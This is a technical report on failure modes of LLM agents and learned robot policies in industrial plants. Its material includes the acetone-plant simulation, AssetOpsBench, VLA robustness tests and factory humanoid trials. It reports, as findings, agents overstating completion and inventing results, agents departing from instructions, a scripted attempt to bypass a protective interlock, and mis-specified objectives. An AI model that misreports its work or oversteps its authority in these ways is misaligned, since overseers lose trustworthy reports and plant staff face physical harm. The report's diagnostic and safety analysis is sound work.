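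In several trials, both models kept proposing more reflux while the reflux drum was draining. Reflux returns liquid from the drum to the column, which generally makes the top product purer, so increasing it is a standard response when purity slips or the top of the column gets too warm. But an extra 10 kmol/h of reflux initially drains the drum 10 kmol/h faster, which brings its level closer to the low-level interlock. The models had been given both the drum's level and the loop that controls the reflux.

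The low success rate is weak evidence of poor judgement, because the researchers picked scenarios that the model had failed. Some of those scenarios may have been among the four in which no single tested action could save production. The proposals to increase reflux are better evidence, because more reflux empties a draining drum faster, which is a mistake even if the plant would have stopped anyway.

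This failure is hard to see from the agent's explanation, which may be fluent and mention all the right equipment. The analyst should instead check which way each command moves the quantity that is closest to its limit. For the drum, this only requires comparing the total flow in with the total flow out.

A correct remedy can also become harmful if the agent repeats it too soon. In one version of the experiment, the agent could make a decision every five minutes, so it could make six more decisions before the slow reactor-pressure loop settled from the first.

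In the failing-vent scenario, the agents only postponed the plant's stop. GPT-5 nano, with no check on its choices, kept cutting the feed and changing the pressure set point. The plant stopped at about 237 minutes, some 50 minutes after the vent had started working normally again. The sign of this error is a series of changes in the same direction, each made before the loop has settled from the last one.

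### Failing to act

In four of the scenarios, one pump fails and a single command can start the healthy spare beside it. The smallest model in the study, Meta's Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, issued no command in any of the four when it ran without a validator. The plant stopped each time, as it would have with no agent.

Lack of time can't be the reason, since the simulated clock stopped while the model worked. Even if it had kept running, the agent would have had about 7 minutes after the reflux pump failed and 71 after the feed pump failed. Diagnosis is also an unlikely reason, because every model in this part of the study received its diagnosis from the same rule-based program, and agents generally recovered from these four faults.

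The small model could also produce the command. It started the spare within 2.5 minutes of each failure when it had to fill in a structured record for each action and got the record back with corrections if the record broke a set of rules. Vyas and Mercangöz suggest that the record and the feedback may have led the model to a usable command, but they changed several things at once, so the experiment can't confirm this.

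The timing of the prompts may also have contributed. In this version of the experiment, the software prompted the agent for a decision once per fault, and again only if another pump failed or a new top-priority alarm came on. An agent that didn't act on the first prompt might not get another before the plant stopped. Prompting again after two minutes without a command would give the agent another chance to act, but it could also lead to needless changes.

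Inaction is easy to miss in a log that lists only commands. The log also has to include each request the software made for a decision and the agent's response. Otherwise an investigator can't tell whether the agent chose to do nothing, produced a command the software couldn't read, or never received the request.

### Doing something nobody asked for

Software enforces an agent's permissions by refusing any command outside them. An instruction such as "report the pressure but change nothing" is part of the text that the model receives, so if the agent also has a tool for changing the pressure set point, only the model's compliance prevents a change.

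In *Evaluating Large Language Model Agents for Automation of Atomic Force Microscopy*, Mandal, Soni and colleagues (2025) had LLM agents operate a microscope that scans a surface with a very fine tip. The agents sometimes departed from their instructions, which the researchers called "sleepwalking" and considered a safety concern. Models that answered materials science questions well could still run the instrument poorly, so a good score on a written test is a weak reason to trust an agent with equipment.

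A microscope is small and slow compared with a reactor, and a laboratory user is usually close by. The result shows that the failure can happen with real hardware, but it doesn't provide a failure rate that a plant could use.

The acetone plant can't provide one either, because its interface refused any command outside the agent's authority. Vyas and Mercangöz tested a scripted agent that tried to bypass a protective function, and their checks blocked it. Because the agent was scripted, the test doesn't show how often a language model would try to do the same.

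An analyst can find this failure by matching each command in the log to the request or diagnosis that led to it. A command with neither is suspect even if it did no harm. The agent's final report may leave out the extra step, so reading the report alone isn't enough.

### Reporting success without checking

The largest collection of agent runs on industrial tasks comes from IBM. *AssetOpsBench* (Patel, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) contains 141 tasks built around four chillers and two air-handling units that cool a data centre. The tasks include retrieving sensor histories, detecting anomalies, linking symptoms to failures and planning maintenance. The sensor data and work orders are real, but the agents worked in a simulated software environment and did not operate any physical equipment.

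In one task, an agent is asked to forecast a chiller's energy use for a particular week, but the chiller's recorded power was zero throughout the days before because it wasn't running. The agent should answer that the data are insufficient. If it returns a plausible number, it has made up the result, and the person who asked would have no obvious reason to doubt it.

A second language model scored each run for task completion, data retrieval and verification of the result. The researchers compared its scores with those of four experts on 40 tasks and found substantial agreement. The best agent in the initial comparison, based on GPT-4.1, completed 65% of the tasks.

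To find out why runs failed, Patel and colleagues analysed 881 of them. They first sorted the failures using an existing list of 14 failure modes for groups of LLM agents. Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail*, applied the same list to agents that manage computer systems. A list that fits both kinds of work is convenient, but it has no special place for physical effects. An automated procedure then looked for failures that the list didn't cover and could add up to two new labels to each run. The most frequent were:

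- ineffective error recovery, in 160 cases
- overstated completion, in which the agent claims to have finished more than it has, in 122 cases
- superfluous or ambiguous formatting of the output, in 110 cases

The paper reports overstated completion at 23.8%, which the counts imply is a share of about 513 new labels, not of all runs. The 122 cases make up at most 14% of the 881 runs. The check against human experts covered only the scores for completion, retrieval and verification, so the failure labels are less certain.

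About 10% of the failures under the existing list were failures to ask for clarification. The researchers then let each specialist agent ask the agent above it questions at any point. They reran the whole benchmark with Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta, and completion rose from 59% to 66%. This is one of the few cases in which someone identified a failure mode, changed the design to address it and measured the result. However, the questions went to another agent. Asking a person takes longer, and there may not be time for that while a drum is draining.

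In *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 ASSETOPSBENCH Challenge*, Patel, Shyalika and colleagues (2026) reviewed 300 submission attempts from a later competition on the same benchmark. All teams had to use the same Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters. The three hardest tasks were work-order tasks in both the public round and the hidden round that followed. The judge scored each of them above 0.73 for hallucination, meaning invented content. An invented detail in a work order could send a technician to the wrong machine.

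Among the better entries, the most common pattern in the programs for carrying out plans, at 28.9%, was to catch errors and continue with partial results instead of stopping. This helps finish a benchmark task, but in a plant it can hide an error that would otherwise be visible, unless the agent clearly marks the result as partial.

*Deployed AI Agents for Industrial Asset Management* (Zhou, Patel and Bhattacharyya, 2026) describes agents used in production to analyse maintenance events and help automate work orders. Site engineers reported diagnosing problems 25–40% faster. One lesson the researchers drew was that the system needs safeguards against hallucination while it runs. The reported benefits come from the developers' own account, and faster diagnoses aren't necessarily more accurate.

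Unverified completion shows as a success report with no independent measurement after it, such as a flow reading after a pump start.

### Errors that build up within a run

An error that nobody catches becomes an input to the next step. If each step of a task has an independent 95% chance of being right, and any error ruins the result, a ten-step task succeeds only about 60% of the time. People often use this calculation to argue against long runs, but it leaves out the agent's ability to notice and correct mistakes.

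In challenge 5 of the simulated factory, an order with one defective block needs at least 41 tool calls, because the agent has to inspect the plate, recycle the blocks and assemble it again. All 30 runs succeeded. If each call had carried a 1% chance of an error that the agent couldn't undo, only about two-thirds would have succeeded. Some runs took as many as 70 calls, which suggests that the agents made mistakes and recovered.

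AssetOpsBench provides similar evidence. Patel and colleagues compared two ways of organising the agents. In one, a supervising agent calls a specialist, checks the result and decides the next step. In the other, a planner writes out every step in advance for other agents to carry out. With advance planning, GPT-4.1's completion rate fell from 65% to 38%, and no model exceeded 46%. The planned runs were also shorter. On tasks for a single specialist, GPT-4.1 averaged 2.6 steps instead of 6.0.

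The researchers suggest that planning ahead lets failures cascade. For example, an agent that planned its steps assuming the chiller was running will still request a forecast after the sensor data come back as zeros. Checking each result before choosing the next step seems to matter more than the number of steps.

Across 22 scenarios in the competition data, the rate of hallucination and the overall quality of the work had a correlation of about −0.93, which suggests that runs with invented content were almost always bad in other ways too. The figure probably exaggerates the link, because the same automated judge scored both, and a poor rating on one could lower the other.

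*AssetOpsBench-Live* (2026), the online version of the benchmark, gives users groups of similar failures along with their scores. Two of its examples are repeated steps and a mismatch between reasoning and action. The orchestrator's loop in the simulated factory matches the first. The reflux proposals may be an example of the second, depending on how the models reasoned about the drum.

To trace an accumulated error, an investigator can start from the final command and follow each number in it back to its source. Every number should lead to an instrument, a document or a calculation based on one of these. If a value first appears in the agent's own text, the error probably started there.

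### Agents working against each other

Two agents can each make reasonable decisions and still produce a bad result together. Suppose one agent on the acetone plant manages product purity and another manages the drum's liquid level. The purity agent lowers the temperature set point at the top of the column, and the controller responds by increasing reflux, which lowers the drum's level. The second agent raises the same set point to save liquid, which makes the product less pure, so the first agent lowers it again.

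This loop takes about ten minutes to settle after a change. If the agents act more often than that, each responds to the other's change before it has taken full effect. An analyst who looked at either agent alone would find a sensible reason for every command. The pattern is visible only in a combined log, where commands from two accounts move the same set point back and forth.

This example follows from how the controls work, but neither the acetone plant nor the simulated factory gave agents conflicting goals, so their results don't measure how often it would happen. The closest test is the factory's challenge 6, in which two orders share one conveyor. The orchestrator solved it in 90% of runs, and the other two arrangements solved it in every run. Sharing the conveyor caused little trouble, but the agents shared the goal of finishing both orders.

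Cooperating agents can also fail through poor communication. The peer-to-peer agents solved the conveyor fault in only half of their runs, and Köhle and colleagues say the diagnosis became diluted as it passed from one agent to the next. An analyst should treat this separately from conflicting goals because the remedies differ. Better messages would help agents that share a goal, but agents with conflicting goals need someone to decide which goal comes first, or a rule that only one agent may change each set point.

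### Objectives that reward the wrong thing

An agent can also harm the plant by doing exactly what its objective rewards. The objective may be a formula that a learning algorithm maximises, a target written into a prompt, or the score engineers use to choose between versions of an agent.

The AssetOpsBench competition had a scoring problem of this kind, though no equipment was at risk. Each track's score was supposed to be weighted 60% on a public test, 30% on a hidden test and 10% on how closely the answers matched in meaning. The two tests were scored from 0 to 100, but the third measure ran from 0 to 1, so it added at most 0.05 points to a score of around 50. In their review of the competition, Patel and colleagues found that putting the third measure on the same scale as the tests would have swapped first and second place.

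The same mistake is easy to make in a plant. Suppose an objective gives 90% weight to throughput, measured in kmol/h, and 10% to purity, measured as a fraction. At a throughput of 100, throughput contributes 90 points and purity at most 0.1. An agent that maximised the total would give up almost any amount of purity for a little more throughput, even though purity has a documented weight of 10%.

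The second problem was that the organisers used public scores to choose which of each team's entries went forward to the hidden round. Among the 13 entries for carrying out plans, public and hidden scores showed no clear relationship, with a rank correlation of −0.13. The public leader fell from 72.73% to 45.45%, which is a drop from eight scenarios solved to five, as each round had only 11. Patel and colleagues conclude that the public scores carried no information about hidden performance. Thirteen entries are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, but the result makes the public score a doubtful basis for choosing an agent.

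The acetone plant's economic score would also be risky as an objective, although Vyas and Mercangöz used it only to evaluate the agents. A stop costs about as much as four hours of impure product, so an agent that maximised this score would make impure acetone for three hours rather than stop the plant once.

Engineers can check for such problems before the agent runs. They can use the agent's objective to score a few past decisions they consider bad, along with the decisions they would have preferred. If a bad decision scores better than the preferred one, the objective needs to change.

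## When the agent is a robot

When an agent starts the wrong pump, an analyst can judge the one command it leaves in the log, but a robot may make several hundred small movements before it drops a part, none of them clearly wrong on its own.

An LLM supervisor leaves movement to a faster controller. In *Large Language Models in the Loop*, Du and Chan (2026) say this controller should be proven stable. A learned robot policy, by contrast, produces the movement itself, and the motor controllers beneath it will accurately follow even a bad path.

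### From camera images to movement

A vision-language-action (VLA) model is a neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. Developers usually start with a model trained on images and text from the web, then train it to copy recordings of people operating a robot by remote control. This second step is called imitation learning.

*More Than Picturing the Future* (Zhang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) used about 60 to 90 recordings for each of four tabletop tasks, such as picking up a red cup and pouring water from a kettle. At each step, its model outputs seven numbers that move and turn the robot's hand and open or close its gripper. Many VLA models predict several steps at once, called a chunk. The robot carries out some or all of the chunk and takes new images, and the model then predicts the next chunk.

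Zhang and colleagues built a model that plans before it moves, but its plans are lists of numbers that the software never turns into text, so an investigator can't read them.

### How a small mistake grows

Suppose a robot learns to insert a part from recordings in which the operator always kept the part within 2 mm of the right line. If the robot drifts 5 mm off, its cameras show a scene that is not in any recording. Its next movement is more likely to be wrong, which takes it further from the situations it learned from. This is called compounding error.

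Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, put a limit on the damage. Let T be the number of steps, ε the chance of a wrong action in situations the demonstrator encountered, and J the expected total cost, with each step costing between 0 and 1. Then

J(learned policy) ≤ J(demonstrator) + T²ε.

The square appears because the robot has T chances to make its first mistake, and that mistake can spoil every remaining step. This is a worst case, but *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) points to problems in which the extra error does grow this fast.

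If each step has a 99.9% chance of success and steps are independent, as the simpler calculation in the previous section assumes, a task of 1,000 steps has about a 37% chance of success (0.999^1000). A robot that moves 50 times a second takes 1,000 steps in 20 seconds.

The two calculations make different assumptions about what happens after the first mistake. If errors are independent, this robot averages one wrong step per task. If every step after the first error is also wrong, it averages about 368. The bound gives 1,000, which is every step, so it guarantees nothing here. A supplier who quotes 99.9% accuracy per step should therefore say whether the figure comes from the recordings or from the robot's own runs, because only the runs include the situations that the robot's mistakes create.

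The limit on the extra cost can be much lower when mistakes are recoverable. Suppose one wrong action adds at most u to the cost if the demonstrator takes over afterwards, and ε is now measured in the situations the robot itself gets into. The extra cost is then at most uTε. With u = 5, this limit is 5 instead of 1,000.

Ross and colleagues proposed a training method, DAgger, to make use of this. The learned policy runs, an expert labels each situation it reached with the right action, and the developers retrain the policy on both the old and new data. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that without further assumptions no algorithm can beat the squared growth, even if it can query the expert. DAgger therefore helps most where mistakes are recoverable. A robot can usually recover from gripping a part crookedly, but not from dropping it into a running machine.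 The method also requires letting an imperfect policy make mistakes on real equipment.

These results assume that each action is either right or wrong, as when an agent chooses from a list. A robot's movements are continuous, and a copied movement is nearly always slightly off. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that the error can then grow exponentially with the number of steps. For example, a 1 mm error that grew by 5% a step would reach 13 cm after 100 steps.

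The result holds even for physical systems that damp out disturbances when left alone. The recordings of the expert can fit two slightly different machines, and a correction that steadies one can destabilise the other. Sending no commands would keep both stable, but it wouldn't copy the expert. In a simulation of such a system, sending no commands eventually produced smaller errors than any of the learned policies.

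The proof covers policies that respond smoothly to the current state, with at most a fixed amount of random variation. Simchowitz and colleagues found that predicting actions in chunks reduced the error in simulation, as did using diffusion policies, which generate a movement by refining random noise. Recordings that cover a wide enough range of situations also help. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) develops the case for chunks and more varied recordings. But a robot that carries out a chunk of 16 steps at ten steps a second does not respond to its cameras for 1.6 seconds, which is long enough for a person to reach into its path.

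Simchowitz and colleagues show that if a system is unstable, no algorithm that learns only from recordings can prevent errors from growing exponentially. A two-legged humanoid is unstable, so it has to learn balance by practising, usually in simulation, or rely on a separate controller for it.

### What happens when the scene changes

Changing the arm's starting pose directly tests compounding error, because a new pose puts the robot outside its recordings from the first step. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models in simulation, changing one thing at a time. The table compares two of them with *EffectWAM*, a model from November 2026, on the same kinds of change.

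| Change | π0 | OpenVLA-OFT | *EffectWAM*, small version |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.2% | 97.1% | 99.2% |
| Camera position | 15.8% | 59.7% | 91.7% |
| Arm's starting pose | 6.6% | 37.2% | 91.4% |
| Wording of the instruction | 61.0% | 81.5% | 93.4% |
| Lighting | 79.6% | 85.8% | 96.5% |
| Background | 78.5% | 92.4% | 99.6% |
| Image noise | 79.4% | 76.7% | 93.4% |
| Object layout | 70.4% | 77.1% | 88.7% |

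The 2025 scores are out of date as a measure of what the best models can do. But the improvement is narrower than the table suggests. On another set of simulated tasks, *EffectWAM* was trained only on tidy scenes, and its success rate fell from 91.8% to 74.2% when the scenes varied. On simulated kitchen tasks, it completed 76.9% of familiar single tasks but 19.4% of unfamiliar combinations. A larger version reached 34% on RoboDojo, a harder benchmark.

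Robots have coped better with changes in lighting than with changes in camera position. In simulation, *RoboLab* (2026) found 90–100% success under changed shadows, colour and brightness, but success often required the wrist camera to stay close to its usual position. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) blocked the cameras of π0.5, a successor to π0, and found 2% success without the wrist camera and 20% without the external one. In *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), the model's success rate dropped by less than two percentage points when light, background or noise changed, but fell to 9.8% when the camera moved. Factories may therefore want a separate alarm for knocked camera brackets.

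Some of the 2025 models performed almost as well when their instructions were reworded, but only because they were ignoring the instructions. Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT a blank instruction, and its success rate on one group of tasks hardly changed. When they asked for tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero, and the models tended to carry out the original task. A factory robot with this fault would keep loading the old part after an order changed, even though its movements would look competent.

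Models can also memorise where things are. The policies in *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt* (2026) scored 0% on five simulated tasks when objects swapped places, even after extra training by trial and error. Fixtures and marked bins protect against this only while they stay in place.

Tests on physical robots are smaller. Zhang and colleagues ran 30 trials of each task under each condition. In the training scene, their model succeeded in 90.8% of trials and π0.5 in 57.5%. The rates were 81.7% and 39.2% with different objects, 89.2% and 42.5% with reworded instructions, and 37.5% and 1.7% with coloured paper over the workspace.

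The researchers trained and ran the competing model themselves, so the comparison may favor their own model. *CLAP* (2026) reports 56.7% for π0.5 in tests that included a patterned tablecloth, new lighting and new objects. The same model's results can evidently vary widely with how people train it and what they change in the test, so a published score can't replace a test at the station where the robot will work.

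Clutter also had different effects in simulation and in physical tests. In simulation, extra objects made only a slight difference to half of the models that Fei and colleagues tested. *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) found that extra objects reduced success on a real robot more than any other change, and that lighting again mattered least.

Wear in the robot can have a similar effect to a change in the scene. *RobustVLA* (2025) reports that small errors in motor calibration or short communication delays led to large failures later in the task. A maintenance team could therefore cause a decision failure by replacing a motor and leaving its calibration slightly off.

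### Noticing a failure during the task

A robot can't avoid every unfamiliar situation, but it might be able to recognise when it is failing. *SAFE* (2025) trains a detector on runs that people have labelled as successes or failures. The detector calculates a failure score while the robot works, and if the score crosses a threshold, the robot aborts the task or a person takes over. The paper also tests the detector on tasks left out of its training, which matters because a plant can't collect failures of every task in advance.

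*VLA-FAIL* (2026) needs no recorded failures. One part checks whether the model's internal response to the scene is unlike its responses during training. This check isn't enough alone, because a robot can succeed in an unfamiliar scene and fail in a familiar one. The other part compares successive chunks of planned actions. If the robot plans 16 steps, carries out eight and plans again, the two plans overlap by eight steps, and a large difference between the plans over those steps suggests erratic behaviour.

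A robot can also be consistently wrong, for example by polishing the same spot over and over. To detect this, *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) adds a second model that uses video of the task to assess whether it is progressing. In the experiments, this model assessed progress twice per attempt, which could catch a stalled task but would usually be too late for a slipping part.

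### What companies disclose about robots at work

The longest published run of a humanoid in a car plant is Figure's at BMW in Spartanburg, South Carolina. According to Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW*, its robots ran for more than 1,250 hours and loaded over 90,000 sheet-metal parts for welding. BMW Group gives the same number of parts, and Assembly Magazine (2025) reports that there were two robots.

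Figure set targets of more than 99% of loading cycles with all three parts correctly placed and no human interventions per shift. It published neither result, though it presumably has the intervention count, since it writes of "every intervention logged". It names the forearm as the most frequent point of hardware failure.

Xiaomi has disclosed more about success rates. Futurism's *Xiaomi Now Using Humanoid Robots to Assemble Electric Cars* reports that its president compared two humanoids to interns and told CNBC they completed 90.2% of their work in a three-hour trial. By July 2026 the company claimed 98% for the same job, supplying nuts at an assembly station, compared with about 99% for people. Chip.pl's *Robot awansował z praktykanta. Tylko jeden punkt dzieli robota Xiaomi od człowieka* (2026) points out that nobody outside Xiaomi knows how it counted attempts, how often people intervened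 or how long each error took to fix. In November, *Xiaomi's humanoid robots complete a full 8-hour shift at its EV factory* (Maxam, 2026), an article researched with AI, reported that the robots had sorted parts for a full shift.

In two other trials, robots moved parts and containers. City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* describes about a dozen Leju humanoids at a Chinese maker of wheel bearings, and Verdict's *Siemens trials Nvidia-powered humanoid robot for factory logistics* covers a wheeled robot at an electronics factory in Germany. The table shows failures per running hour, calculated from the companies' claims by assuming that the success rate applies to every cycle, part or container.

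| Deployment | Running time | Claimed success | Implied failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure at BMW | Over 1,250 hours | Only a target, above 99% | Under 0.3 if it met the target |
| Xiaomi, supplying nuts | 3 hours in March | 90.2%, later 98% | 4.6, later 0.9 |
| Leju at a bearing maker | About 1,000 hours | Above 98% | Up to 1.2 |
| Humanoid at Siemens | Over 8 hours | Above 90% | Up to 6 |

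At a success rate of 98%, someone might still have to attend to the robot about once an hour. None of these percentages distinguishes a missed grip, which the robot can retry, from a part dropped into a machine. The Leju total also covers the whole group over a year, so each robot ran for only about 70 to 85 hours. Loading took the robots 35–40 seconds, compared with about 15 for a skilled worker. They also needed extra training because of oil on the floor, changing light and people walking past.

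These robots repeat a few tasks in places their developers know well. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports Figure's claim that a newer system completed 56% of household trials in 30 unfamiliar homes.

### How robots injure people

Official injury records mostly describe conventional robots, which repeat programmed paths. *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) identified 41 deaths. Stationary robots accounted for 83% of them, and in 78% the robot struck the worker while moving under its own power, often during maintenance.

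*Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders, Şener and Chen, 2024) identifies 77 robot-related accidents in the severe injury reports that US employers filed between 2015 and 2022. Stationary robots were involved in 54, mainly causing finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso. Mobile robots were involved in the other 23 and mostly broke legs and feet. Employers file these reports only for the most serious injuries, so the count excludes bruises and near misses.

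A robot's task may have little to do with the injury it causes. In 1984, a die-casting operator in Michigan entered a robot's working area, apparently to clear scrap metal. The back end of the robot pinned him against a steel safety pole, and he died. The US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) investigated and recommended barriers, interlocked gates and better training.

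VLA models appeared under that name only in 2023, after both sets of records end, so the records can't show whether learned policies are safer or more dangerous than programmed robots. They do show that people get hurt when they are close to a machine that can move. A learned policy adds to that danger because the robot's path can change from one cycle to the next, whereas a technician can learn where a programmed arm will swing. Before anyone could compare the two, injury reports would need to record what was controlling the robot.

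### When stopping is dangerous

A robot usually stops when a failure is detected, but what happens next depends on how it stops. IEC 60204-1, the standard for electrical equipment on machines, defines three categories of stop. Category 0 cuts the power immediately, category 1 brings the machine to a controlled stop and then cuts the power, and category 2 stops it but leaves the power on.

A gripper that holds a part by suction may drop it if the power cut also stops the vacuum pump. Keeping the power on isn't always safe either. If the robot in the pouring task freezes with the kettle tilted, the water keeps flowing. A robot that has trapped someone can do more harm by holding its position, so rescuers need a way to move the arm without power.

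A humanoid needs power to stand, so a category 0 stop, which cuts power immediately, makes it fall. It weighs about as much as an adult and may be holding a part. A category 1 stop, which brings the robot to a halt before cutting power, is better only if the robot has time and space to sit or kneel. A mobile robot on wheels stays upright but may stop in an aisle, where it can block an escape route or hold up other vehicles. The designer therefore has to choose a fallback for each stage of the task, such as putting the load down before stopping, and check that it still works when the learned policy has failed.

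### What the safety standards cover

The main standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, revised in 2025. Part 1 covers the robot, and part 2 covers the whole application, including the gripper, the workpiece and the surroundings. The revision incorporated earlier guidance on robots that share space with people, including how to limit contact force. ISO 3691-4 covers driverless industrial trucks. Humanoids fit neither standard well, because both are written for machines that stay upright without power. ISO has been drafting a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that balance actively.

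Much of ISO 10218, the safety standard for industrial robots, applies regardless of what produces the robot's motion. A safety controller that slows the arm when someone approaches works the same way whether a vision-language-action (VLA) model or a fixed program is moving the arm, much as the reflux drum's interlock works regardless of who chose the set point. The controller doesn't check whether the robot has the right part or is putting it in the right place.

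The harder problem is the risk assessment, which starts from the robot's intended tasks and foreseeable misuse. An engineer can go through a programmed robot's tasks and paths one by one, but there is no complete list for a robot that accepts free-form instructions. A contact force that is harmless when the robot is holding a foam block may be dangerous when it is holding a knife. ISO 10218 also sets no acceptance threshold for a learned policy's behaviour and no rule for how much testing to repeat after retraining, although new training data can change every movement the robot makes.

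## Tracing how one wrong decision spreads

A wrong command first changes one pump, set point or record. The damage can appear much later, in equipment the agent has no authority over. In the acetone plant that Vyas and Mercangöz simulated, a failed feed pump at the front of the process stops production 71 minutes later by emptying the reflux drum at the other end. An analyst who has traced that path in advance knows which level to watch and how long operators have to act.

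Errors travel through a plant by five routes, and one error often uses several of them in turn.

| Route | What delays the error | What damps it | What amplifies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | Vessels that take time to fill or empty | Mixing with good material | A purity limit that condemns a whole tank |
| Energy | The heat stored in vessels and their contents | A reaction that slows as it cools | A reaction that speeds up as it heats |
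| Control loops | Spare capacity in the valve or pump | The controller's correction | A wrong reading or set point, which misdirects the correction |
| Shared data and records | The time until another program reads the value | Comparison with an independent measurement | The number of machines that use the value |
| Schedules and buffers | Parts waiting between stations | Spare stock and slack time | Orders that each supplier enlarges to rebuild its stock |

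### The acetone plant

The feed pump sends 100 kmol/h of isopropanol into the reactor, which converts 70% of it. The liquid then flows to the ten-tray distillation column. Most of the remaining isopropanol collects in the reboiler and leaves at 26.8 kmol/h.

Three of the eight controllers hold the liquid levels in the reactor, drum and reboiler by changing the flow out of each vessel. Six of the eleven interlocks shut down the plant.

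The plant is hypothetical. Industry normally makes acetone from isopropanol in the gas phase, at much higher temperatures, but Vyas and Mercangöz altered the reaction rate so that the reaction would run in liquid at about 336 K. The times below therefore apply only to the simulator, though the routes by which the error spreads exist in many real plants.

### Material

Each of the four single-pump failures stops the plant if no agent acts, but after very different delays.

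| Pump that fails | Minutes until the plant stops | What triggers the stop |
|---|---|---|
| Reflux | 7 | Almost no liquid on the column's lowest tray |
| Product | 12 | Reflux drum too full |
| Bottoms (reboiler outlet) | 39 | Reboiler too full |
| Feed | 71 | Reflux drum too empty |

The delay depends on how far a level is from its limit and how quickly the difference between inflow and outflow moves it. A tray holds little liquid, so losing the reflux has an effect within minutes. The reactor holds about half an hour of feed, and its controller reduces the outflow as the level drops, so a shortage of feed reaches the column gradually.

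An error can also spread when materials mix. Suppose the acetone collects in a tank that holds ten hours of production. Normal product is 94.2% acetone by moles, and the purity limit is 90%. If an agent's mistake lowers the purity to 85% for four hours, the full tank averages 90.5% and can still be sold. After five hours it averages 89.6%, and the plant loses all 40 tonnes, including the 20 that were good when they went in. Because the good product dilutes the bad, the plant has to divert the bad product while the tank's average still meets the limit.

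### Energy

The effect of a temperature error depends heavily on how the process responds to heat. The reaction in the simulated plant absorbs 68 kJ for each mole of isopropanol it converts, or about 1.3 MW at the normal rate. If the reactor loses its heating, it cools and the reaction slows. The slower reaction absorbs less heat, so the reactor then cools more slowly.

The error then spreads through the process material. Unreacted isopropanol passes to the column and ends up in the reboiler, which has to remove more liquid than usual. The condenser faults described earlier also start to spread through material, because the loss of cooling leaves too little liquid in the drum.

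Many industrial reactions release heat. A rise in temperature speeds up such a reaction, which then releases more heat. An analyst needs to know whether a reaction releases or absorbs heat before estimating how much time there is to respond to a wrong heating or cooling command.

### Control loops and the leaking drum

A controller can compensate for a disturbance, as it did when the cooling water warmed by 3 K, but only until its valve is fully open or fully closed.

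The drum leak is a good case to work through because the arithmetic is short. The drum's content changes at the rate

condensate in − reflux − product − leak.

In normal operation, the drum's net inflow is 153.2 − 80.0 − 73.2 − 0 = 0 kmol/h. A leak of 100 kmol/h makes it −100 kmol/h. The level controller then cuts the product flow from 73.2 kmol/h, and once that flow reaches zero, the net inflow is 153.2 − 80.0 − 0 − 100 = −26.8 kmol/h, so the drum drains more slowly.

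Assuming that condensate and reflux stay at their normal values, these rates give an estimate of how long the drum takes to fall to its low interlock. In the scenario where the product pump fails, the drum's level rises by 1.22 kmol a minute and reaches the high interlock, at 45.37 kmol, in 12.4 minutes, so it must start near 30.2 kmol. The low interlock acts at 10.59 kmol, so the drum can lose about 19.6 kmol before that happens.

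At 26.8 kmol/h, that would take 44 minutes, and at 100 kmol/h it would take 12. But the controller needs time to close the valve. It cuts product flow by 12 kmol/h for every kmol the drum loses, so the flow reaches zero about 6.6 minutes after the leak starts, when the drum has lost 6.1 kmol. Allowing for this delay reduces the estimate without an agent from 44 minutes to 37.

| Case | Estimated minutes from leak to stop | Simulated minutes |
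|---|---|---|
| Leak, no agent | 37 | 36 |
| Leak, then the product pump fails 4 minutes later, no agent | 38 | 37 |
| Leak, and the agent lowers the drum's level set point | 12 if product keeps flowing at its normal rate | 13 |

The simulator's clock starts ten minutes before the leak, so Vyas and Mercangöz report the stops at about 23 minutes with the agent and 46 minutes without it. The estimate is close for such a simple balance, but it leaves out the rest of the column.

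In the middle row, adding a second fault makes the plant last very slightly longer, because the pump failure stops a flow that the controller was about to stop anyway. Counting faults is therefore a poor way to predict how bad a combination will be.

The agent's command had the opposite effect. With a lower set point, the same level counts as too high, so the controller lets more product out. Lowering the set point by 5 kmol immediately adds 60 kmol/h to the requested product flow. The stop times imply that the drum lost an average of about 90 kmol/h with the agent and about 33 kmol/h without it. The leak was the same size in both runs, so most of the difference comes from product that the controller would have held back without the agent's command.

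Another run used an agent whose proposals went through a simulation first. That agent cut the feed and raised the target temperature at the top of the column. The top-temperature controller reduces reflux by 7 kmol/h for each degree the target rises, so more liquid stayed in the drum. On the same rough balance, reducing reflux by about 6 kmol/h would have made the liquid last until the simulator repaired the leak, 46 minutes after it began. The reduction actually needed could differ, because the column's other controllers would also change the condensate flow.

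A control loop can also carry a sensor error into the plant. When Vyas and Mercangöz tested the misreading pressure sensor, the controller acted on the false reading and moved the plant away from its usual operating range. This larger disturbance developed about 32 minutes after the fault began, long after the monitor had confirmed the fault. An agent that acts in that first half hour can still prevent most of the physical effect.

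### The vent fault and corrections that outlast it

If left uncorrected, the failing hydrogen vent eventually causes a problem elsewhere by overfilling the reboiler at the base of a column. The cause is probably a loss of heat in the reactor. At 4.0 bar, the first pressure interlock stops the reactor's heating but leaves the feed on, so more unreacted isopropanol reaches the reboiler.

In its unvalidated run, GPT-5 nano made feed cuts and pressure changes that kept the plant running past 178 minutes, when it would otherwise have stopped. The plant was still running when the vent was repaired ten minutes later. It stopped at about 237 minutes, with the reflux drum nearly empty.

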